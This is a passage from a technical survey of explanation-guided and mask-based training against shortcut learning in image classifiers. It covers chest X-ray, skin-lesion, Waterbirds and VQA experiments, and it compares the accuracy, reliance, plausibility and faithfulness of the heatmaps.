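| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The site correlation lowered the AUC of standard training by 0.23, and the best use of masks recovered only 0.07 of this. That gain is uncertain, because the standard deviation for training on masked images was 0.09. ActDiff and GradMask improved the heatmaps much more than they improved the AUC.

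In the view task, standard training did far worse than chance because the network had learned to rely on the view, and the test set reversed the link between view and label. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap between its heatmaps and the radiologists' boxes fell slightly, and it also fell with two other kinds of heatmap. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Its advantage in overlap was clear only for input gradients, which it trains directly. When Viviano and colleagues made heatmaps by hiding parts of the image and measuring how much the output changed, GradMask and standard training both had an overlap of 0.08.

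When site or view was unrelated to disease, the masks barely helped and some methods seriously hurt performance. Training on pneumonia boxes alone reduced the AUC from 0.76 to chance.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. This would explain why networks trained to ignore the background still had high heatmap scores there. They point out that none of the methods can remove a shortcut inside the mask, and conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location. The view task fits this explanation well, because the view changes the whole image. The site task is a weaker test of expert knowledge, because a circle is a much cruder mask than a radiologist would draw.

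They caution that heatmaps and accuracy may be more closely related elsewhere, because they tested only medical images, with small training sets and very large shifts. The results for the gradient penalty are also uninformative, because the automatic search for settings chose the lowest permitted strength, 0.0001, in both X-ray tasks with a correlation, which left the penalty almost switched off.

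### How much of the gain came from the validation set

The validation images in these experiments had the same reversed correlation as the test images, so tuning on them favored networks that ignored the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues repeated the tests with validation images that had the same correlation as the training set. They set λ to 1 for every method and kept the other settings. In the site task, training on masked images reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for standard training. But in the view task, ActDiff fell to 0.33, below the 0.37 for standard training.

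ActDiff's penalty was nearly as strong in this test as before (λ was 1.6 in the earlier one), so the penalty alone can't explain the earlier gain. The validation images also determined when training stopped, and stopping at a favourable moment probably explains much of that gain.

Another check supports this. When they allowed much smaller values of λ, the search selected about 10⁻¹² for the view task, which practically removes the penalty, and the AUC was 0.71. The learning rate in that run was several hundred times lower than in standard training, which may have mattered more than the penalty. The jump from 0.20 to 0.68 is therefore good evidence that accuracy can improve without better heatmaps, but poor evidence that ActDiff's mask caused the improvement.

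Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation images from a different environment, which does not require knowing what the shortcut is. A hospital would need labelled images from elsewhere before training ends.

### Masks that leave out useful context

An artificial reversal from 90% to 10% is more severe than most real shifts between hospitals. In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) tested ActDiff and the gradient penalty on more natural shifts. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax in NIH X-rays, using outlines of the collapsed area as masks, then tested them on three sets of images from other hospitals and one set from older NIH patients.

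Both methods did worse than standard training on all four. ActDiff lowered AUC by 3.6 to 9.1 points and the gradient penalty lowered it by 0.3 to 2.4, though the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

Parmar and colleagues suspected that the outlines excluded useful evidence, so they examined recordings of where experts looked while reading the X-rays. The experts had looked across most of the lungs, and a radiologist confirmed that the outer parts of both lungs matter for this diagnosis. With masks of these areas, ActDiff scored an average of 6.3 points higher than with the narrow outlines, almost matching standard training. The two methods beat standard training only with a training set about seven times as large, and then by an average of 1.35 points.

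The lesion is therefore not always the right "object". A mask that covers only the lesion can penalise core features outside it, which Ghitu and colleagues found does more harm than leaving some of the shortcut unpenalised. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) takes a similar precaution by expanding automatic lung masks to include neighbouring structures.

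### Coloured patches on skin images

Masks can also mark the shortcut itself. In a widely used collection of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. *Interpretations are useful* uses these images to test contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP).

CDEP follows a chosen group of pixels forward through the network. At each layer, it splits every unit's output into a part due to those pixels and a part due to everything else. At the final layer, the two parts add up to the class score, and the penalty reduces the part due to the patch. Unlike a gradient penalty, this requires no second derivatives, so it uses much less memory. CDEP also allows training only the last layers of a network. A program found the patches by their unusual colour, so no one had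 to draw masks.

The table gives the AUC, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard training, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but only by 0.02 over standard training, and leaving out the training images with patches achieved half of that gain. The gradient penalty's low score probably reflects the training more than the method. Memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. In later skin experiments by Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty caused no such drop.

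The test also omits the most dangerous case, a melanoma with a patch beside it, because the dataset has no such image. A network that has learned "patch means benign" would be most likely to fail there. On images without patches, the network only lacks a cue it used in training. The benefit of removing the shortcut could therefore be larger than 0.02, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

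### Teaching the network to locate the disease

Saab and colleagues used masks without a heatmap. They trained networks either to draw a box around the disease or to label every pixel as diseased or not, and used the output to classify the image.

An ordinary label marks the whole X-ray as positive, including any chest tube, while pixel labels mark most of the tube's pixels as negative. Every treated patient then provides evidence that a tube is not a pneumothorax. Saab and colleagues prove, for a simplified model in which the shortcut and the disease never overlap, that the shortcut carries less information about the disease as the labels become more precise. With exact outlines, it carries none within the area labelled as diseased.

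They measured AUC on the test images where the shortcut fails, which show either pneumothorax without a tube or a tube without pneumothorax. For melanoma, they used ISIC images in which seven shortcuts, including hair, rulers and dark corners, had the opposite correlation with the label at test from the one in training.

| Training labels | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 0.46 | 0.36 |
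| Boxes | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Outlines | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Outlines helped substantially in both tasks, and AUC on all the pneumothorax images rose too, from 0.91 to 0.93. Boxes did not help with melanoma. Saab and colleagues suspect this is because the boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines and so included more of the shortcuts. The network trained on outlines still depended most on shortcuts that tend to overlap the lesion, such as hair, and least on dark corners, which rarely do.

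This is the clearest evidence that masks work when the shortcut and the disease appear in different parts of the image. Saab and colleagues state that the approach struggles when the shortcut overlaps the disease or is spread evenly over the image. The pneumothorax test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment shows robustness to the chest-tube shortcut but not to a change of hospital.

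For 10,000 images with disease, Saab and colleagues estimate that boxes would add $280 to the cost of labeling and outlines would add $12,200, assuming 45 clicks per outline, one second per click and a clinician paid $100 an hour. But just 300 outlines of diseased areas raised the AUC on the difficult pneumothorax images by about 20 points. In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, Hooper, Chen and colleagues argue that newer training methods have made outlines cheap enough to reconsider the usual preference for image labels.

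Researchers can also build a system to address one particular shortcut. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, locate the lungs, then look for pneumothorax in the whole lung area and in smaller patches. They report similar performance on images with and without chest tubes.

### ISNet

The most favourable results for a heatmap penalty come from Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. Their method, ISNet, penalises heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each unit among the unit's inputs:

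R_j = Σ_k (w_jk · a_j / z_k) · R_k

Here a_j is the output of unit j, w_jk is the weight from unit j to unit k, z_k is the total input to unit k, and R is the share of the score that each unit receives. For example, if a unit with a share of 5 gets 8 of its total input of 10 from one unit and 2 from another, it passes back 4 to the first and 1 to the second. Bassi and colleagues add a small constant to z_k to make the maps more stable and less noisy.

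The penalty compares the size of the scores outside the mask with their average size inside it, so the network can't reduce it by making the whole heatmap fainter. It covers positive and negative scores in the heatmaps of every class, so the background's influence can't go unpenalized in the heatmaps of other classes. Setpal and Liu later addressed that problem with ContrastiveCAM. Training takes longer as the number of classes grows, but the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

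Bassi and colleagues first added to each image a geometric shape that indicated its class. On photographs of three dog breeds, a classifier with standard training scored 0.93 when the shapes indicated the correct breed and 0.07 when they indicated the wrong one. These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. ISNet scored 0.55 both times, about the same as standard training without added shapes.

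The medical tests used shortcuts that were already in the data. No large open collection had enough X-rays of every kind, so researchers often combined collections from different hospitals. For tuberculosis, all the sick patients came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another, so disease and source matched in every training image, as bird and background do in Waterbirds-100. The test images came from other sources. For COVID-19, the network had to distinguish the disease from other pneumonia and from healthy lungs, again with test images from different hospitals.

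| Training method | COVID-19: F1 | Tuberculosis: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.550 | 0.728 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 0.466 | 0.676 |
| Lungs cut out in training and at test | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.809 |

On tuberculosis images from the same sources as the training set, standard training had an F1 score above 0.985 and ISNet scored 0.974. ISNet's lower score would be expected if it no longer relied on a shortcut that worked only on those sources. For COVID-19, a program drew the lung masks automatically, so the gain required no new expert annotation.

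Ignoring the background may not explain the whole gain. ISNet did much better than the method that cuts out the lungs, even though that method hides the background completely. Bassi and colleagues suggest that a network trained on cut-outs may learn to use the shape of the lungs. Errors in the cut-outs on unfamiliar X-rays could also contribute to the gap. Neither method can remove a difference in contrast inside the lungs, which may be one reason ISNet's tuberculosis AUC stayed near 0.81.

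When Bassi and colleagues trained on cut-out lungs and tested on whole X-rays, the COVID-19 score fell to 0.217. In Viviano and colleagues' site task, by contrast, training on masked images was among the better methods. Their circular mask left most of the chest visible and filled the rest of the image with shuffled pixels, so their training images looked much more like the test images than the cut-out lungs did.

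### Recent tests at other hospitals

Sourget and colleagues also tested their PadChest networks on whole X-rays from NIH. Training on the lungs alone reduced the AUC from 0.72 to 0.53 for effusion and from 0.72 to 0.58 for an enlarged heart. The second drop is expected, because the lung mask removes the heart. With a rectangle that included both heart and lungs, the AUC for an enlarged heart was 0.67. Pneumothorax was the exception, with the AUC rising from 0.56 to 0.60 with lung-only training. Because the test images were whole, the results combine the loss of the shortcut with the harm from testing networks on images unlike those they were trained on. They show that training on the lungs alone is a poor remedy by itself, but they don't rule out a penalty that keeps the background in the training images.

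Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used masks only to check heatmaps. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays in the standard way, then tested them at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each diagnosis, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest and whether that concentration helped identify wrong answers.

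Adding the measure to the network's own confidence hardly helped detect errors, improving AUC by at most 0.011. For the convolutional network, after accounting for confidence, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. A rule fitted at NIH therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi.

The hospital also affected the networks in a way that heatmaps would not show. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) above most patients without it, with an AUC over 0.82. But with the cutoff chosen at NIH, it detected fewer than 1% of edema cases there, compared with 42% at NIH.

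In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

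## Whether a better heatmap means a better model

Heatmaps can improve while the network depends on the shortcut as much as before, although researchers often present better heatmaps as evidence that explanation supervision has worked. In Viviano and colleagues' X-ray view task, for example, the method with the best heatmaps did no better than guessing. To find out whether a mask has changed what a network relies on, researchers have to measure the network's behaviour as well as its heatmaps.

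### Four things to measure

Researchers can measure a network's behaviour in two useful ways. Its accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, such as waterbirds on land, shows whether it can do without the shortcut. Researchers can also measure its reliance, meaning what it actually uses, by showing it the object alone and the shortcut alone. A network that classifies an empty lake as "waterbird" but can't classify a duck on a grey background relies on the lake.

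Two others concern the heatmap. Plausibility is how well a heatmap agrees with the region a person considers relevant, usually the object mask. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what drives the prediction. If a network recognises shoes by a red square in the corner of the picture, a heatmap that highlights the square is faithful but implausible. One that highlights the shoe instead would be plausible, but it would misrepresent what the network uses.

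A heatmap penalty rewards plausibility directly, so higher plausibility can't show whether the network now uses the object or still relies on a shortcut that the heatmap no longer shows. The second case can happen through a shift in background scores, which ContrastiveCAM cancels out.

### An experiment with clothes on photographs

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured all four on the same networks. They pasted small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from the Fashion-MNIST dataset onto photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The networks had to classify each item into one of ten categories, and the item's outline served as the mask.

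They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background that went with the item's category, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set kept the same proportion, and in another they assigned the shortcut at random, so it matched in 10% of the images.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and also trained a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. They tested four ways of using the mask, which they took from an earlier method, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022). Each adds a term to the usual label error:

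- Sufficiency is the label error on a copy of the image that shows only the object, against an average background.
- Uncertainty penalises the network for favouring any category when a circle covers the object.
- Invariance is the share of the heatmap that lies outside the mask.
- Alignment is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the mask.

Sufficiency and Uncertainty are forms of mask-based augmentation, while Invariance and Alignment are heatmap penalties that use the size of the input gradient as the heatmap. Invariance is in effect the Energy loss of Rao and colleagues, since lowering the share of the heatmap outside the mask raises the share inside it. Alignment is also lower when the heatmap fills the mask evenly. If the mask covers two pixels and the whole heatmap lies on one of them, Invariance is zero, its best value, but Alignment is 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29.

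### Which objectives changed the network

Sufficiency helped most, raising accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the heatmap penalties raised it by at most 1.6. The clearest gains came when the shortcut was a square or a background and matched the item in most training images. Uncertainty rarely helped, and no objective made a noticeable difference when the training images had no shortcut. Several gains came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still held, as one would expect from a network that uses the shortcut less.

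The two-cue model from earlier sections shows why cut-outs can help when the whole images stay in the training set. Suppose the background always matches the bird, and each step trains on the whole images and the cut-outs with equal weight. The model can classify the cut-outs only by the bird feature, so the bird weight keeps growing after the background has made the error on whole images small. After roughly 500 steps, the bird contributes more to the score than the background, and the model classifies mismatched images correctly. But the background weight never falls, so the cut-outs make the shortcut relatively less important without removing it.

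Masks helped much less with the colour cast. A cut-out of a tinted shoe is still tinted, so Sufficiency leaves the shortcut in the training images. The heatmap penalties were more competitive here, but their gains were also small. A difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners poses the same problem.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance by subtracting the network's accuracy on the shortcut alone from its accuracy on the object alone. After standard training, the ResNet-18 relied more on the coloured square than on the object, even when the square matched in only half of the training images. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the object when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often lowered accuracy on the object alone as well.

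The reliance test favours Sufficiency because its object-only images have the same average background as the cut-outs Sufficiency trains on, so a gain on this test may partly reflect training on such images. The drop in accuracy on the shortcut alone and the higher accuracy on whole images with random shortcuts are better evidence.

### Heatmaps that changed more than behaviour

Invariance and Alignment had a much larger effect on the heatmaps, raising the share of the heatmap on the object by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency produced smaller gains. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

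The improvement also depended on the method used to make the heatmap. It was clear for input gradients and two other gradient-based methods, but weaker and less consistent for three methods that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Those three directly measure the network's response to altered images, so the difference suggests that some of the improvement was specific to gradients and did not reflect a change in what the network used to classify images.

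To score faithfulness, the researchers hid parts of the image in order of their heatmap scores, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest. If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the highest-scoring parts should soon change the answer, while hiding the lowest-scoring parts should leave it unchanged for a long time. The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

Here n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps from the highest score downwards, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way for steps from the lowest score upwards. The cube gives the early steps most of the weight.

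Faithfulness did not track accuracy or plausibility. When the background matched in 95% of the training images, Sufficiency improved the ResNet-18's accuracy and reliance but lowered the faithfulness of all six kinds of heatmap. When the shortcut was a square that matched in 95% of the images, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in this case the heatmap had shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour had. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) takes a similar position, as its title indicates.

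The way the score is calculated may be partly responsible. Suppose the test has four steps, and hiding the parts the heatmap ranks lowest changes the answer only at the last step. If the network relies on a small square and the heatmap marks it, hiding the highest-ranked quarter of the image changes the answer at the first step, and the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. If the network instead relies on the whole object, the answer may change only at the second step, giving a score of 0.42 + 0.13 = 0.55 even if the heatmap is just as accurate. A network that stops relying on a square could therefore score lower on faithfulness without its heatmaps becoming misleading.

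The experiment is also limited by its small, artificial images and by heatmap penalties that used only input gradients. Penalties on deeper layers, which worked better for an ordinary network in Rao and colleagues' tests, might have done better here too. The researchers chose the strength of each objective by accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, so the gains are best cases, and someone without such images might not achieve them. Choosing it by plausibility instead made the heatmap gains more consistent but did not change which objectives produced them. The vision transformer gave similar results overall, with less room for improvement.

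A similar gap between heatmaps and accuracy appears on more realistic images. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on photographs of pets and flowers and on breast ultrasound scans. They added a loss term that raises the average Grad-CAM score inside the object mask and lowers it outside, and compared this with training on rough target regions from CLIP.

With object masks, the heatmaps overlapped the object by 34% to 81%, compared with 2% to 13% with the CLIP regions. The heatmaps were also more faithful, in that the networks lost confidence much faster when Hundal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels. But the object masks gave higher accuracy in only 9 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. None of the test images had an altered shortcut, so we can't tell from this comparison which networks would have done better once a shortcut failed.

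### Random regions as a control

If rough target regions work as well as accurate ones, the benefit may not come from telling the network where the object is. Any extra term in the loss changes training and may, for example, stop the network from fitting the training data so closely, which can help when the test data differ. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by supplying the wrong regions.

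In visual question answering (VQA), a network answers a question about a photograph. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training, the network can take a shortcut and answer from the question alone, often correctly. In the dataset VQA-CP v2, the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to make the network use the photograph by training it to have larger gradients on regions that human annotations mark as relevant.

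Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with the human regions, with the importance scores reversed so that irrelevant regions ranked highest, and with random scores. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human annotations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
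| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions made no difference. All versions lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They also lowered accuracy on an ordinary VQA dataset, where the usual answers stay the same. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by weakening the link the network had learned between questions and answers. To check this, they tried a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the scores of all answers, including the right one, towards zero. Accuracy was 48.9% when they applied this penalty to only 1% of the training data.

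A control with random regions tests whether a gain in accuracy comes from the information in the annotations or from side effects of the extra loss term. If accuracy is the same with random regions, the annotations can't explain the gain, though they may still have affected the network. When HINT was trained with human regions, the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones in 29.8% of cases, a higher share than with irrelevant or random regions. The human annotations therefore improved the heatmaps slightly but didn't improve accuracy.

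The result also doesn't show that masks are useless against a shortcut in the image. The equivalent control for Waterbirds would give each photograph a mask from a different photograph. Setpal and Liu's distorted masks are a weaker test because they partly overlap the originals.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate these methods. Networks for this task often receive automatically detected image features instead of the photograph, and those features frequently lack the information needed to answer the question. An annotation can then direct the network to a region whose features don't represent the relevant object. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when the test conditions avoid this problem.

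### When plausible heatmaps go with correct answers

VisFIS passed the random-region control. Ying and colleagues tested it on three question-answering datasets in which the usual answers again differed between training and test. The table shows results on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the objects relevant to each question. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones, multiplied by 100.

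| Training method | Accuracy with shifted answers | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 28.6 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8% | 22.7 |

The full method's gain depended on the human annotations, since its accuracy fell to 33.3%, below standard training, when the annotations were random. Part of the benefit of Sufficiency didn't depend on them. Hiding random parts of the image raised accuracy to 39.1%, which gave more than half of the gain from hiding the irrelevant parts. The full method gained two to three points over standard training on the two datasets of real photographs, and about one point with a stronger network on CLEVR-XAI.

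The full method had the highest accuracy but less plausible heatmaps than standard training. Alignment was the most effective single objective here, although it did little for accuracy in the clothes experiment. This difference may be because these networks receive a list of detected objects, so an annotation refers directly to the units they process, whereas the gradient in an ordinary image classifier is spread over thousands of pixels.

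Ying and colleagues also grouped about four million individual predictions by how faithful their heatmaps were. In the most faithful group, the answer was right about 90% of the time when the heatmap agreed best with the human annotation and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. In the least faithful group, agreement with the annotation had almost no relation to accuracy. This is a correlation, and easier questions could produce both plausible heatmaps and correct answers. Still, it suggests that a heatmap's plausibility helps predict whether the answer is correct only when the heatmap is faithful.

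They then tested whether measures of reliance could replace a test with shifted answers. On ordinary test images, they measured whether each network could answer from the relevant regions alone, whether irrelevant regions changed its answer, and how confident it was without the relevant regions. Across many networks, ordinary accuracy alone correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted test. Adding the three measures did not improve the prediction (0.85). Good scores on such measures therefore cannot replace testing on images where the shortcut fails.

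### Heatmaps as a way to find shortcuts

Correcting a network during training, as in explanatory interactive learning, assumes that a person can recognise a shortcut from the network's heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. In each task, one category came with a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

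They first confirmed that each network used its shortcut. Adding the cue to images of other categories changed the network's answer to the associated category more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for networks that had not learned the shortcut. They then compared heatmaps from both kinds of network with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

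Heatmaps usually highlighted a visible tag, but often did so even when the network ignored it. For dog pictures with a tag, the similarity between the input gradients and the ideal map was 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't. On the hand X-rays, the network that relied on the tag scored higher, as it should, but the difference was small (0.65 and 0.56). None of the methods reliably revealed a dependence on background blur, which has a location in the image but is hard to see.

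Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. For networks with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The only group with a median below 3 had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, including the cue, instead of heatmaps.

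Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that heatmaps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained another classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, it was right 72% to 83% of the time for pictures of simple flat shapes and at least 98% for pictures of three-dimensional ones. It often succeeded even on images that didn't contain the shortcut. However, it had learned from networks with the same planted shortcut, so the method would not directly help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is.

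A more basic problem is that heatmaps may depend mainly on what stands out in the image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. In the third, no training picture had it.

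The networks in the first condition used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet in all three conditions, and with all five heatmap methods, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, gave similar maps.

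The way some heatmaps use pixel values explains part of this. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods tested, multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and a reference value, usually zero. With a reference of zero, a bright pixel whose value is 0.9 and average gradient is 0.2 gets a score of 0.18. If the encoding is reversed, so that 0 stands for white and 1 for black, the same pixel has a value of 0.1. An equivalent network then has a gradient of −0.2, and the size of the score falls to 0.02, although the image and the network's behaviour are unchanged. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding and retrained the networks, several of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more.

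Despite these results, a highlighted watermark isn't necessarily an error. A network that has never encountered a watermark may respond to it, and a faithful heatmap should then mark it. When the watermark is equally common on both animals, a network may use it to infer what the animal underneath looks like. But a person who sees the highlighted watermark can't distinguish these harmless uses from a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of convolutional network, and they didn't test plain input gradients or Grad-CAM, the heatmaps that many penalties use. They did test layer-wise relevance propagation, the basis of ISNet. So ISNet's better accuracy at other hospitals is much stronger evidence for it than its heatmaps are.

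### More faithful heatmaps and better targets

Supporters of heatmap training can reply that it should work if the heatmap is faithful and the target is correct. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) also makes faithfulness a condition for success. Its method trains the heatmap to follow the object when the image is rotated or otherwise transformed, and the paper reports that the networks then relied more consistently on the same evidence. The method needs no annotations because the target is the network's own heatmap for the original image. If that heatmap highlights a shortcut, the training could make the network rely on the shortcut more consistently.

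The best case for a well-chosen target comes from engineering. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a growing crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moved. They first compared seven kinds of heatmap for faithfulness and other qualities, and chose a variant of Grad-CAM that did well. Their target was the area of high stress around the crack tip, calculated from fracture mechanics. This area is physically related to the tip's location in every specimen.

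They also trained networks with deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image, a control similar to the one with irrelevant regions. In the table, lower is better for both the prediction error and the faithfulness score. The faithfulness score measures how well the prediction holds up without the most important pixels. The "single region" column gives the share of predictions with exactly one connected marked area in a new experiment with a different specimen and load. All figures are averages over ten networks.

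| Target for the heatmap | Prediction error | Single region, new experiment | Faithfulness score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress area, sharp edge | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51, 0.36 |
| High-stress area, gradual edge | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47, 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52, 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60, 0.60 |

Both physical targets lowered the prediction error and made the heatmaps more faithful, while the misleading targets made them less faithful. Since every guided network had the same kind of extra loss term, the location of the target must have mattered. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that a heatmap penalty can be useful in this case because the target has a causal basis.

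The evidence that the networks generalise better is mixed. The sharp-edged target did best in the new experiment, but the one with a gradual edge did worst, and its results varied by 28 points between networks. Talies and colleagues had no correct answers for those images, so they could only count how many predictions marked a single area. A network could do well on this measure and still put the crack tip in the wrong place.

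## What can be achieved without object masks

Even a rough mask takes an annotator most of a minute to draw, so masks are worth drawing only if information that is quicker to collect works less well. An annotator can tell at a glance whether a photograph shows water or land, and some methods use only the ordinary class labels.

The easiest option is to randomly alter the training images more strongly. Roder and Schweighofer tried blending pairs of photographs, pasting patches of one into another and changing the colours at random. On Waterbirds-95, this left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged (74.3%, compared with 74.9% for standard training). Without the 240 mismatched images, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that such alterations make the classifier depend more on the background.

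### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses a label for the background of every training image. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on the training images in group g. In practice, the program gives each group its own weight. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η·L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the group weights to add up to 1. It then trains the network on the weighted loss.

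Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, η is 0.5 and the losses are as follows:

| Group | Share of training images | Loss | Weight after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 16.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 0.1 | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 1.0 | 25.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 2.0 | 42.0% |

If the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have 99% of the weight after ten updates. In real training, their loss falls as their weight grows, and weight then shifts to the group with the next-highest loss. Under standard training, the average loss in this example is 0.157, and halving the loss on waterbirds on land would lower that average by only 0.012.

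The group DRO objective has no effect once a network has memorised its training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained with group DRO at ordinary settings classified every training image correctly, but only 76.9% of test images in the worst group. Group DRO did better when they prevented a perfect fit. With weight decay 10,000 times the usual strength, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for standard training. With early stopping, it was 86.0% and 6.7%. Both measures limit how much the network can memorise, and standard training then lowers accuracy on the rare groups because they hardly affect the average.

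Models also generalise worse on small groups. With strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group but by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

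### Just Train Twice

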